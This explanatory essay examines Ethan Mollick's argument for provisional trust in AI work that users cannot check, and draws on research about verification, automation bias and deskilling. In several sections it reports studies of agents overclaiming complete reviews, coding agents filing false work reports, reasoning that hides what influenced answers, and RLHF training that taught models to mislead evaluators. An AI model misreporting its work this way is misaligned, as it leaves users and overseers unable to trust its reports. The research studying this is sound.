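# Ethan Mollick's "On Working with Wizards": trusting AI work that users cannot verify

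## What does "On Working with Wizards" argue?

Ethan Mollick published the essay *On Working with Wizards* on September 11, 2025 in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He argues that AI systems now turn vague requests into sophisticated finished work through a process the user neither sees nor takes part in. He calls such a system a wizard. Because users often cannot confirm that the work is fully correct, he advises "provisional trust", which means accepting work when it is useful enough for the purpose, without proof that every part is right.

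Mollick is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, where he studies how AI affects work and education. *Learning to Live With AI* (2024), a Wall Street Journal review of his earlier book, notes that he teaches management, not computer science. He writes as a heavy user who tries each new model on his own work, and the essay's evidence comes from three tasks for which he gave the AI instructions and graded the results himself.

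### Co-intelligence, agents and the jagged frontier

The earlier book was *Co-Intelligence: Living and Working with AI*, which came out in April 2024, when using AI mostly meant typing to a chatbot. Its four rules were to use AI for everything, in order to learn where it is strong and weak; to be "the human in the loop" who supplies judgement; to treat the AI as a person and tell it what kind of person to be; and to assume that something better will soon replace whatever AI you are using. The first rule is needed because, as Mollick told Stanford Seed (2024), an institute at Stanford's business school, nobody knows what AI is good for inside a particular job, not even the companies that build it, so users have to find out by experiment. He thought ten hours of use was about enough to start getting a feel for it.

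"On Working with Wizards" challenges the rule about keeping a human in the loop. In the book, the person who matters most is the one who reviews and judges what the tool produces, and Global Relay's *Book review* quotes Mollick's advice to stay in that role even as AI "requires less human help". Mollick (2024), in *I, Cyborg*, described how he did this. Sometimes he divided the labour, choosing the statistical method himself and leaving the graphs to the AI. At other times he and the AI passed work back and forth. When stuck on a paragraph, he would ask for ten versions, use almost none of the text, and carry on writing with a better idea of where to go. Either way, he saw every intermediate piece. Mollick (2026), in *The twilight of the chatbots*, later summarised co-intelligence as a cycle of asking for something, checking it, and asking for the next step, which means a mistake can go unchecked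 for only one step.

This cycle ends with agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as code and web search. Mollick explained in *Real AI Agents and Real Work* (2025) that agents had long seemed far off because AI makes mistakes, and one mistake in a long chain of steps could spoil the whole task. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, but a small improvement to 99.9% raises that figure to about 90%. The largest new models of 2025 could also correct many of their own mistakes, so a single one no longer had to spoil the task. Users no longer had to guide each step, but they also no longer saw it. Mollick described the change as a move from partner to audience. In June 2026, *What it feels like to work with Mythos* recast the user as a patron who commissions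 the work.

This matters mainly because people cannot tell in advance which tasks an agent will get right. In 2023, Mollick and several co-authors named this difficulty the "jagged frontier", meaning the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly, which people cannot predict from how hard a task seems to them. The peer-reviewed version of their study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and GPT-4, then the most capable model available. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI finished 12.2% more of the work and did it 25.1% faster, with better quality. On a business problem that the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, 84% of consultants working without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with AI and 60% of those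 with AI and a short introduction to prompting. The answers written with AI still scored higher for coherence.

The frontier has moved a long way since GPT-4 but remains uneven. In his next book, *Co-Existence*, Mollick (2026) writes that AI can win a gold medal at the Math Olympiad but cannot reliably count the objects in a picture or recognize when to say "I don't know". This last weakness matters for wizards because a system that does not mark its guesses presents them as confidently as its findings.

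### Three requests and what came back

Mollick began with a video about what had happened in AI since his book *Co-Intelligence*. He requested it from NotebookLM, a Google application that works from documents the user supplies, after giving it the book's text and about 140 of his newsletter posts. The video was ready in a few minutes. He went through it several times and checked every fact. The numbers were right, including scores on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test for language models) and results from a neurosurgery exam that he could not remember having cited. He thought the tone was a little bombastic and that the video should have mentioned he was only one of several authors of the Boston Consulting Group study, but he found no substantive errors. He could not find out how the system had chosen its points or its slides.

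The video was relatively easy for Mollick to check because he had written its source material. Even so, checking it took several viewings, and confirming the facts in a summary doesn't establish whether a different selection of facts would have served the viewer better.

Mollick next tested GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model for paying users and the one that felt most like a wizard to him. He gave it his job market paper, the research that a new academic shows to prospective employers. The paper had taken him more than a year to write, many of the best people in his field had read it, and a major journal had published it after peer review. He asked the model to criticise the paper's methods, work out better ones and apply them.

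After 9 minutes and 40 seconds, the model produced a detailed critique. It had apparently written and run code to test his results, including a Monte Carlo analysis, which estimates how a result behaves by simulating it many times with random inputs. It also reinterpreted the fixed effects in his statistical models, the terms that absorb stable differences between the units under study. It concluded that the paper's main claim held up, but reported a small error that no reader had noticed, an inconsistency between numbers in two tables that the paper had never explicitly connected.

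Mollick checked, and the error was real. But he had no idea how the model had found it, or whether it had done the other things it reported as described. An author can confirm that two tables disagree by looking at them, but can't check a report that a simulation found nothing wrong as directly without running the simulation again. Finding the error was striking, but it was also the easiest part of the model's work to confirm, and it only indirectly supports the reassurance about the main claim. Mollick went on to ask GPT-5 Pro many other questions, such as whether census data showed AI use falling at large firms. He wrote that he had not yet caught it in an error, but that this did not mean there were none.

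The last test was closer to ordinary office work. Mollick's entrepreneurship classes use an exercise about the finances of a small company that makes desks to teach planning under uncertainty. He gave the old multi-sheet Excel file to Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model that had recently gained the ability to work with files, and asked it to rebuild the exercise around a cheese shop while keeping the point of the lesson. From that one instruction, Claude worked through the lesson plan, the spreadsheets and their formulas, and within minutes produced a new file with entirely new data. It also repaired the spreadsheet twice without being asked and tested its answers several times.

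Mollick checked the result carefully and judged it very good. He would have done a few things in the formulas and business model differently, such as assuming fewer business days per year, but he considered this a difference of opinion, not an error. That is fair for a classroom exercise. In a real shop's budget, however, the number of business days directly affects the sales forecast, and someone who had never built such a model might not notice that the number was an assumption they could question. Mollick then asked for a PowerPoint presentation for the cheese shop. The slides were a solid start on an investor pitch, without major errors, but they weren't ready to use. He offered this as a small example of jaggedness, because the same system had done one job better than the other for the same business. In both cases, he knew exactly what Claude had done only through its own summaries.

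Mollick found no factual errors in any of this work, only minor formatting errors and choices he would have made differently. He compared the work to what a graduate student might produce in a couple of hours, or longer for the paper. By the end of the essay, he describes the nine minutes as replacing "a week's worth of analysis", so his estimate of the time saved is loose. He acknowledges that the sample is limited, because he was an expert in all three tasks and chose examples from inside the frontier.

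### The argument in steps

Mollick does not number his premises, and the essay is more conversational than any list, but the reasoning comes down to these.

1. **The user takes no part in the process and sees at most a summary of it.** Claude listed its steps in outline, GPT-5 Pro gave less and NotebookLM almost nothing. Nobody at the AI companies selected the steps either, because these agents learn their own approach through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results. Mollick doubts that a full record would help much, since a reader would need to be expert in several fields to follow it.
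2. **Full checking costs too much or exceeds the user's competence.** To know that a document has no errors, somebody has to go through every detail, and some work is too sophisticated for its recipient to check at all.
3. **The results are usually good.** Here Mollick relies on his three tests and on his wider experience with the same models.
4. **The better the system, the harder its errors are to notice.** A driver whose GPS fails soon reaches a dead end, and a viewer who dislikes a film that Netflix recommended can turn it off. A flawed analysis of a research paper gives no such signal. As Mollick puts it, "competence and opacity rise together".
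5. **Handing work over costs people the practice that builds judgement.** Each task that goes to a wizard is one on which the user might have developed the expertise needed to evaluate the wizard's work.

From these he concludes that users should often extend provisional trust.

The first three steps support the conclusion. If people can neither supervise the process nor fully verify the product, they can do the work themselves, go without it, or accept it unproven. When the results are usually good, accepting them will often look best. The other two steps cast some doubt on it. Mollick's confidence in the results comes from not finding errors, but if errors get harder to notice as systems improve, not finding them is weaker evidence than it used to be. And if users lose practice, they get worse at finding errors. Mollick acknowledges this tension, which he calls a paradox, but still recommends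 trust.

A reader who commented under the essay disputed its starting point, arguing that opacity is a design choice because an agent is a loop of calls to various tools, and its makers can decide to show them. The reader described watching Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as it worked, and stepping in when it was about to finish with a test still failing. Mollick's own examples lend this argument some support. The three products hid different amounts, and NotebookLM hid the most, although he found a different model the most wizard-like. Mollick would presumably reply, as he does in the essay, that seeing the steps is of little use to someone who cannot judge them. That reply works for a user without the relevant training, but less well for the programmer who caught the failing test.

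### What Mollick recommends

Mollick first advises readers to learn when to use a wizard, when to work with AI as a co-intelligence, and when to leave AI out. He writes that the back-and-forth of co-intelligence still beats a machine alone for many tasks, but that for a growing number of others it is best to hand over the request and trust the result. Telling these tasks apart requires knowing what AI can and cannot do well in one's own field, and the only method he has ever offered for learning that is to use AI a great deal.

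He also wants people to become "connoisseurs of output rather than process", who choose among the results an AI offers and learn, over many attempts, to sense when it tends to succeed and when something is off. Mollick admits that this creates a hard problem for teachers, because a connoisseur needs to know the field. He asks how anyone can train students to verify work in subjects they have not mastered when AI keeps them from mastering those subjects, but the essay does not answer the question.

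Mollick's last recommendation is to trust AI work provisionally, by asking whether it is useful enough for its purpose instead of whether it is completely correct. By this standard, the cheese shop spreadsheet could pass as a class exercise and fail as the basis for a bank loan. Mollick doesn't specify in the essay how much checking each use needs, but he gave an example later the same month. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduce the findings of an economics paper from its data, which would have taken a person many hours. He then spot-checked the results and had GPT-5 Pro reproduce Claude's reproduction. Everything agreed, which gave him some evidence for partial trust with little effort, and he accepted the outcome.

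### Work that cannot be checked and work not worth checking

The essay makes two different claims about checking AI work. The first is about time. Mollick writes that checking every detail sometimes takes far less time than doing the work and sometimes a lot more, and where it takes more, a full check would cancel the benefit of using AI. The second is about ability, because sometimes the work is so sophisticated that "you couldn't check it if you tried". Mollick doesn't distinguish between the two claims when he justifies provisional trust by writing that perfect verification "is becoming impossible".

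The right response depends on whether checking takes too long or the user lacks the knowledge to do it. If the problem is time, users can check more when an error would do serious harm and less when it would not, and anything that makes checking faster solves part of the problem. More time does not help users who lack the knowledge to judge the work. They need an expert, another way to test it, or evidence of how reliable the system is on similar tasks.

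Mollick's examples support the claim about the effort of checking much better than the claim about users' ability to check. He was qualified to judge all three results, and did so. He could not establish how the systems had worked or whether GPT-5 Pro had really done everything it listed, because the process was hidden. Even the evidence on effort is mixed. In September 2025 OpenAI released a test built on professional tasks that took human experts an average of four to seven hours, and by Mollick's account the experts who graded the results needed about an hour for each. They judged quality without verifying every detail, but this took them a fraction of the time needed to do the work.

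In a sense, perfect verification was never available. An inconsistency between the tables in Mollick's paper remained through more than a year of writing, many expert readers and peer review, and everyone who relied on the paper in those years trusted it provisionally.

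## Does AI work become harder to check as it gets better?

Some AI work does become harder to check as it gets better, but usually not because its steps are hidden. Mollick's argument treats two separate problems as one. The first is process opacity, the user's inability to see or understand how a system did the work. The second is output verification, which means establishing that the finished work is correct, whether or not anyone knows how the system produced it. A user can have either problem without the other. Anyone who can test a result has little need to know how the system produced it, so the case for provisional trust depends mostly on output verification.

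### Hard to produce, easy to check

A clear example comes from mathematics. The Jacobian conjecture is that a map built from polynomials, which turns one list of numbers into another, is reversible as a whole if it is reversible near every point. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the conjecture is false in three dimensions and credited the company's model Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated the same day, confirmed the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

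The counterexample is a map defined by three short formulas. To confirm it, a reader first works out a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which is −2 everywhere, so the map is reversible close to every point. The reader then puts in three different points and gets (−1/4, 0, 0) each time, which shows that the map is not reversible as a whole. This last step takes only arithmetic with fractions. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, called it "an extremely quick verification". Finding the formulas was harder. Tao counted 1,299 equations that all had to hold at once, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 adjustable coefficients, and he thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to succeed.

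Mathematicians can be certain of the result without knowing how Fable reached it. They later worked out a geometric explanation, though Tao still had no fully satisfactory reason for one step of it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complained that the AI had given no explanation. They could explain which terms appear in the formulas but not their coefficients.

Computer-checked proofs extend this to results that no person could check by hand. The AI writes its proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step. A person still has to check that the theorem's statement and definitions mean what they should, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

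A market analysis is hard to check in full. Suppose a bicycle maker asks an agent whether to start selling in Portugal and gets back thirty pages in favour. Somebody can look up each figure, but the recommendation also depends on which competitors the agent left out, which countries it chose for comparison and how fast it assumed demand would grow. No calculation settles whether those choices were sound. Omissions are especially hard to catch, since checking every sentence on the page won't reveal them. If the company goes ahead and loses money, it may still not know whether the analysis was wrong or its sales team was bad.

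Mollick's comparison with GPS is about this difference. The way GPS picks a route is as opaque to most drivers as a wizard's process, but they can trust it because noticing a wrong route takes no expertise or extra work. Even so, a driver on a route ten minutes slower than the best one will probably never know. The bicycle maker can't count on being able to check the work before relying on it, as mathematicians can with a proof, or on discovering errors while using it, as drivers do with a wrong turn.

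Whether people can check AI work depends more on the kind of task than on how good the system is. Better systems matter indirectly, because people give them longer and vaguer tasks, which leave room for more choices that the user isn't told about.

### Would it help to see the steps?

The reader who objected under Mollick's essay called opacity a design choice. A dispute over Claude Code, which the reader had praised for its openness, supports this view. In early 2026 Anthropic condensed the default display, so developers saw how many files the agent had read but no longer which ones. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) explained that the first version could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but the agent now often ran for minutes, hours or days, and its output could overwhelm users. A setting would bring the file names back.

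Several developers were unhappy. One, a chief technology officer, wanted to see within three seconds which files the agent was opening, because that was enough to catch it working on the wrong part of the business. In another post, bcherny wrote that the interface also hid the model's reasoning by default, "since most people don't look at it". The objection is correct that Anthropic made a choice, but Anthropic made it in large part because runs were getting longer.

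Mollick answered in 2025 that following the steps takes expertise. By June 2026 he had also answered that the record would be too long to be worth following.

User studies give Mollick some support. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its steps. Each study had twelve participants. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. One participant, ordering a pizza, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although there were only two.

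The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the answer was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's process was reasonable. With only twelve participants, the study cannot rule out a modest gain in accuracy. But participants still missed errors even though they could see the agent's steps and the errands needed no special training.

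### Do the reports match the work?

A display of steps is useful only if it shows what the system did. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this for written reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, selected the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

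Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. A keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but in only about 28.6% of their final answers, which are what most users read.

The research does not show that AI work gets steadily harder to check as models improve. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models trained to reason through reinforcement learning were much more reliable than ordinary models such as GPT-4o at describing the cues that had influenced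 them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports that reasoning models tend to be more faithful, though with lapses. Mollick's claim that competence and opacity rise together therefore fits only some generations of models.

Exam questions with hints are also very different from office work. Someone who receives finished work mostly wants to know whether the agent did what its report describes, and researchers can check that by comparing the report with the log. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready to ship. They counted a file as touched if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9%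 of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading, either claiming a complete review or omitting the gap.

Claude Fable 5 did the most thorough work, touching every file in 47 of its 100 runs. In 40 of the other 53, its report did not disclose the gap. A client whose report mentioned no gaps would have had close to an even chance of holding an incomplete review. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Among incomplete reviews, reports from more capable models were about as likely to be misleading as those from weaker ones. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates should not be assumed to apply to all agent work.

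Evidence from ordinary use is milder but points the same way. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents. Of 339 claims in the study that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case the agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done, but it had sent them to the wrong place. The real test results made its report more convincing. According to a summary of earlier research in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), most such episodes waste people's effort and reduce their trust but do no damage.

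These studies strengthen Mollick's point that he couldn't be sure what the systems had done, but they weaken his answer to the reader's objection. Smyth and colleagues needed only the log and a counting script, and no knowledge of payments, to establish that an agent had never opened a file. Judging whether an agent took the right steps may require an expert, but checking whether it took the steps it reported requires much less expertise. Users can't make that check if the product hides the record.

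### From wizard to patron

In June 2026 Mollick tried Claude Fable before its release and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He asked for an isochrone map, which shows how far a person can travel in a given time. He had given many earlier models the same task, and none had come even halfway to a useful result, because it requires researching thousands of journeys and making many small decisions. His prompt asked for real data on flights, trains, driving and walking, for a choice of cities, and left nearly everything else open.

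Fable suggested imitating the look of the 1881 map, and Mollick agreed. Fable then worked for several hours, using other AI agents to research travel times. They retrieved more than 2,200 flights, rail timetables from France to Japan, and road speeds for each country from academic papers. Meanwhile, Fable wrote the code, then launched more agents to test it. Mollick noticed that many remote places, such as Greenland, had only estimated times, and told Fable to find the real ones. This time it organised groups of agents that tested one another's findings. They looked up the sailings to Pitcairn Island, in the Pacific, and found a route from Ottawa to Grise Fiord, a settlement in the Canadian Arctic.

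Mollick was impressed, as were some people who discussed the essay on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Others looked up places they knew. One user reported many nonexistent flights in their region, including some that had never existed, which old data could not explain. The same user thought the map overlooked faster routes through major hubs and allowed too little time for immigration checks. Another wrote that the map showed most of northwestern Canada as reachable by road, although Google Maps shows no roads across much of it. A third asked how Mollick had verified the research at all.

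These are users' reports, and nobody in the discussion audited the whole map, but they show how a map like this can be checked. The map marked Greenland's times as estimates, so Mollick could see that they were. But a nonexistent flight looks just like a real one to anybody who doesn't live nearby. People with local knowledge found problems within hours after the essay appeared. No single person has that knowledge for the whole world, so Mollick could not have done this check alone. He was also lucky that his subject was a map, because people look up their own town on a map. A confidential report to a company's board would have had no such readers.

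Mollick's most ambitious project was research software that Fable named Concord. His research often requires someone to rate messy answers, for example on how innovative an idea is. AI can do the rating, but comparing its judgement with that of human raters had been difficult and expensive. He had Fable write a 19-page design document and then build the software, which took nine and a half hours. As an expert, he found some errors and omissions, several of which came from the design he had asked for, and had Fable correct them. He spent about an hour with the results and supposed that a software engineer would fix the remaining bugs. A developer on Hacker News called that assumption dangerous and unrealistic.

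Concord supports Mollick's argument better than any of his three examples from 2025. Mollick knew the subject, yet an hour of checking was not enough to establish that nine and a half hours of AI work was sound. The software is meant to help researchers decide when they can rely on AI ratings, so an error he missed could affect every study that uses it.

The experience led Mollick to recast the user as a patron, who describes what he wants, pays for it and judges the result, while the system makes hundreds of small choices out of sight. "I no longer steer; I commission", he wrote. But a patron commissions a single artist, he added, and Fable is more like a whole studio whose floor the client never visits. He recalled his older image as one in which the user was the wizard chanting the spell, though in 2025 the wizard had been the AI. The sociologist Mark Carrigan, responding to the essay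 in *The declining potential for agency with LLMs* (2026), agrees that users can no longer exercise the sustained control they had over the models of 2025.

Mollick conceded that better interfaces might restore some of this control, and his reader had made a similar argument the year before. But he thought it more likely that "the black box is the price of the power". Someone who commissions work can accept a black box if they can judge what comes out of it.

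### Fewer errors, and harder to find

A well-known experiment appears to support Mollick's claim that errors get harder to notice as systems improve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The study used two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program.

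After the training, people approved the models' work 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, but the work was barely more correct. With one version of the training, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For wrong programs, the rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

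Later work undercut much of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, was not given the passage. The system therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to sound right instead. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gap between seeming right and being right did not appear. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they still consider the underlying risk plausible.

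Even taken at face value, the experiment does not test Mollick's claim, because the models in it hardly improved. It shows what can happen when training rewards persuasion and the system has no way to be correct. It leaves open whether a system that is improving also makes more convincing mistakes.

If AI work does become harder to check as it gets better, that could mean either that checkers catch a smaller share of the errors or that a larger share of the work people accept is wrong. The two readings lead to different advice. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system gets 80% of 1,000 pieces of work right, and a checker accepts all the good work and catches 70% of the bad. The checker stops 140 of the 200 bad pieces and lets 60 through, so 30% of the errors are missed. But the checker accepts 860 pieces in all, so about 7% of the accepted work is bad.

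If a system gets 98% of 1,000 pieces right but makes errors so subtle that the same checker catches only 20% of them, 16 of the 20 bad pieces get through. Only about 1.6% of the accepted work is bad, so the user is better off even though checking has become much less effective. A steep fall in the ability to spot errors is therefore compatible with Mollick's advice to trust the system.

This reassurance depends on the system being right 98% of the time, which the user cannot observe. The checker in this second case stops four pieces in a thousand. Suppose instead that the system gets only 92% right and hides its errors so well that the checker catches 5% of them. The checker would still stop four in a thousand, but 7.6% of the accepted work would be bad. The two systems look identical to the user, and Mollick's remark that he had not yet found an error in GPT-5 Pro's answers fits either one.

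A patron who is pleased with the better system may also commission five times as much work from it, and would then accept 80 bad pieces, up from 60 with the old system. If the new commissions are larger, each error may do more harm.

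## What happens to people who rely on work they cannot check?

People who rely on AI work often check it less than they could, and early evidence suggests that they can also become less able to check it. The first effect is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it or using one's own judgement. The second is deskilling, the loss of a skill from letting a machine do the work. They need different remedies, because someone who has lost the skill cannot solve the problem just by deciding to check. Mollick warns about deskilling in his essay, and had written earlier about automation bias in *Co-Intelligence*, using an experiment with recruiters as evidence.

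### Does better AI make people careless?

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, and had each judge 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew which decisions were right. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and he told them roughly how accurate it was.

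He expected the 85% AI to produce worse decisions than the 75% one. In his model, a recruiter uses the AI's signal to calculate the probability that a candidate is good, and investigates only if that probability lies between C and 1 − C, where C represents the effort that investigating takes. A more precise AI pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter investigates less often and misses more of the AI's remaining errors. The model assumes that a recruiter who investigates always decides correctly.

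Recruiters with the better AI paid less attention to applications than those with the weaker one. They followed the AI's advice 74% of the time, compared with 53% for the weaker AI. Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the weaker AI spent about 10 seconds more, and those with the better AI spent about as long as those without AI. So the difference in effort arose because the weaker AI made recruiters work harder than they did without AI, rather than because the better AI made them noticeably lazier.

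The evidence that this harmed their decisions is thin. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, about 74.4% with the better AI and about 75.4% with the weaker one, and the one-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be due to chance. The only evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions than the better one is a borderline result on a ten-point score that also counted the recruiters' confidence. Mollick writes in his book that recruiters with high-quality AI decided worse than those with no AI, but the paper's figures do not show this.

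Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation, but scored about 11 points less because they overruled it. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, since the descriptions of the two systems differed in only a few words and a percentage, but he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. His criticism exposes the weak point in the model. Checking less does harm only when the checks would have removed more errors than they added, and recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

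### Errors that people could have caught

The Boston Consulting Group experiment is a clearer case of harm. The researchers chose a problem to make GPT-4 fail. Most consultants without AI solved it, but fewer of those with AI did. They had to decide which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that consultants with AI also spent less time on the problem. They took 31 minutes on average, compared with about 38 for those without AI. Consultants who had AI and an introduction to prompting took 26 minutes and were right least often. Since the researchers assigned the groups at random, many of the consultants who got it wrong with AI would probably have got it right alone. The experiment shows what can happen when AI fails,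 but it doesn't measure how often that happens, and it tested a model from April 2023.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026), two of Mollick's colleagues at Wharton, call the extreme form of this "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces their own reasoning. Shaw and Nave tested it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

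In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven puzzles each, and 238 of them could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to a random selection of puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. People with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with AI were also more confident (77% versus 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

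The 79.8% figure makes people look more careless than they were. More than half of the answers people gave without AI were wrong, so many of those who accepted a wrong answer from the chatbot would have been wrong anyway. People consulted the chatbot and accepted its answer on about 42% of the puzzles where it was wrong, but having it available lowered their accuracy on those puzzles by only about 14 percentage points. By a rough calculation, a third of the wrong answers they accepted replaced answers they would have got right.

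The third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would make people check more. Half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% in the other half, and solved 45.5% of the puzzles where the AI was wrong, compared with 30.7%. But when they had no AI, people with the same rewards and feedback were right 64.2% of the time. Evidently, many of them wanted to solve the puzzles and could have, but still accepted the AI's wrong answer. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the payments and the feedback together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. This matters because someone who commissions a market analysis may be motivated to check it but will not learn within seconds whether it was right.

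Participants worked on short puzzles in a single session, with an AI that was wrong far more often than most people would tolerate at work. Over several weeks, people might learn to distrust such an AI, or become less careful with one that was nearly always right. Shaw and Nave add that deferring to a system more accurate than oneself can be sensible, so often accepting its answers does not by itself show bad judgement.

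Doctors are also vulnerable, even with training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o and their usual reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into GPT-4o's advice on three cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the AI, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

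Doctors whose AI advice contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't establish how many of the errors the doctors could have caught, and some of the gap may reflect how much the correct advice helped the other group. The trial also included no untrained doctors, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it evidently did not eliminate it.

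Forshaw (2026), a cognitive scientist at Harvard, offers an explanation in *It took Claude two sentences to convince me I’d invented something new*. She argues that people usually examine their thinking when something prompts them to, such as uncertainty or two versions that disagree, and that a fast, confident answer with its own reasoning removes those prompts. She also describes research at Aalto University in which people using ChatGPT on logic problems did better but overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew most about AI overestimated the most. If she is right, a wizard's finished document should be harder to question than a chatbot's draft. None of these experiments tested that, since the participants worked with chatbots or simple recommendations, not agents.

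### Supervision without practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about deskilling in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). In the industrial plants and aircraft she wrote about, designers automated whatever they could and left people to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation, because something unusual has gone wrong, but automation removes the routine work that kept people in practice. The first supervisors of an automated plant had once run it by hand. Bainbridge saw that the plant depended on the skills they had learned that way, which their successors would never have the chance to acquire.

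Bainbridge also anticipated much of Mollick's problem. When a computer decides faster than people can, or weighs more factors, its supervisor cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge thought this was an impossible job to give a person, while Mollick recommends provisional trust in a similar situation. She also concluded that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice.

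Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of this among doctors who perform colonoscopies. They measured the share of examinations without AI in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. Forshaw reports that this rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%, among 19 experienced doctors in Poland after three months of routine AI use.

The study was observational and compared examinations from before and after AI was introduced, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to having help, rather than lost their skill in three months. That would be closer to automation bias and probably easier to reverse. A study that randomly assigned some doctors to work without AI, and later tested whether the others recovered with practice,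 would help distinguish between these explanations.

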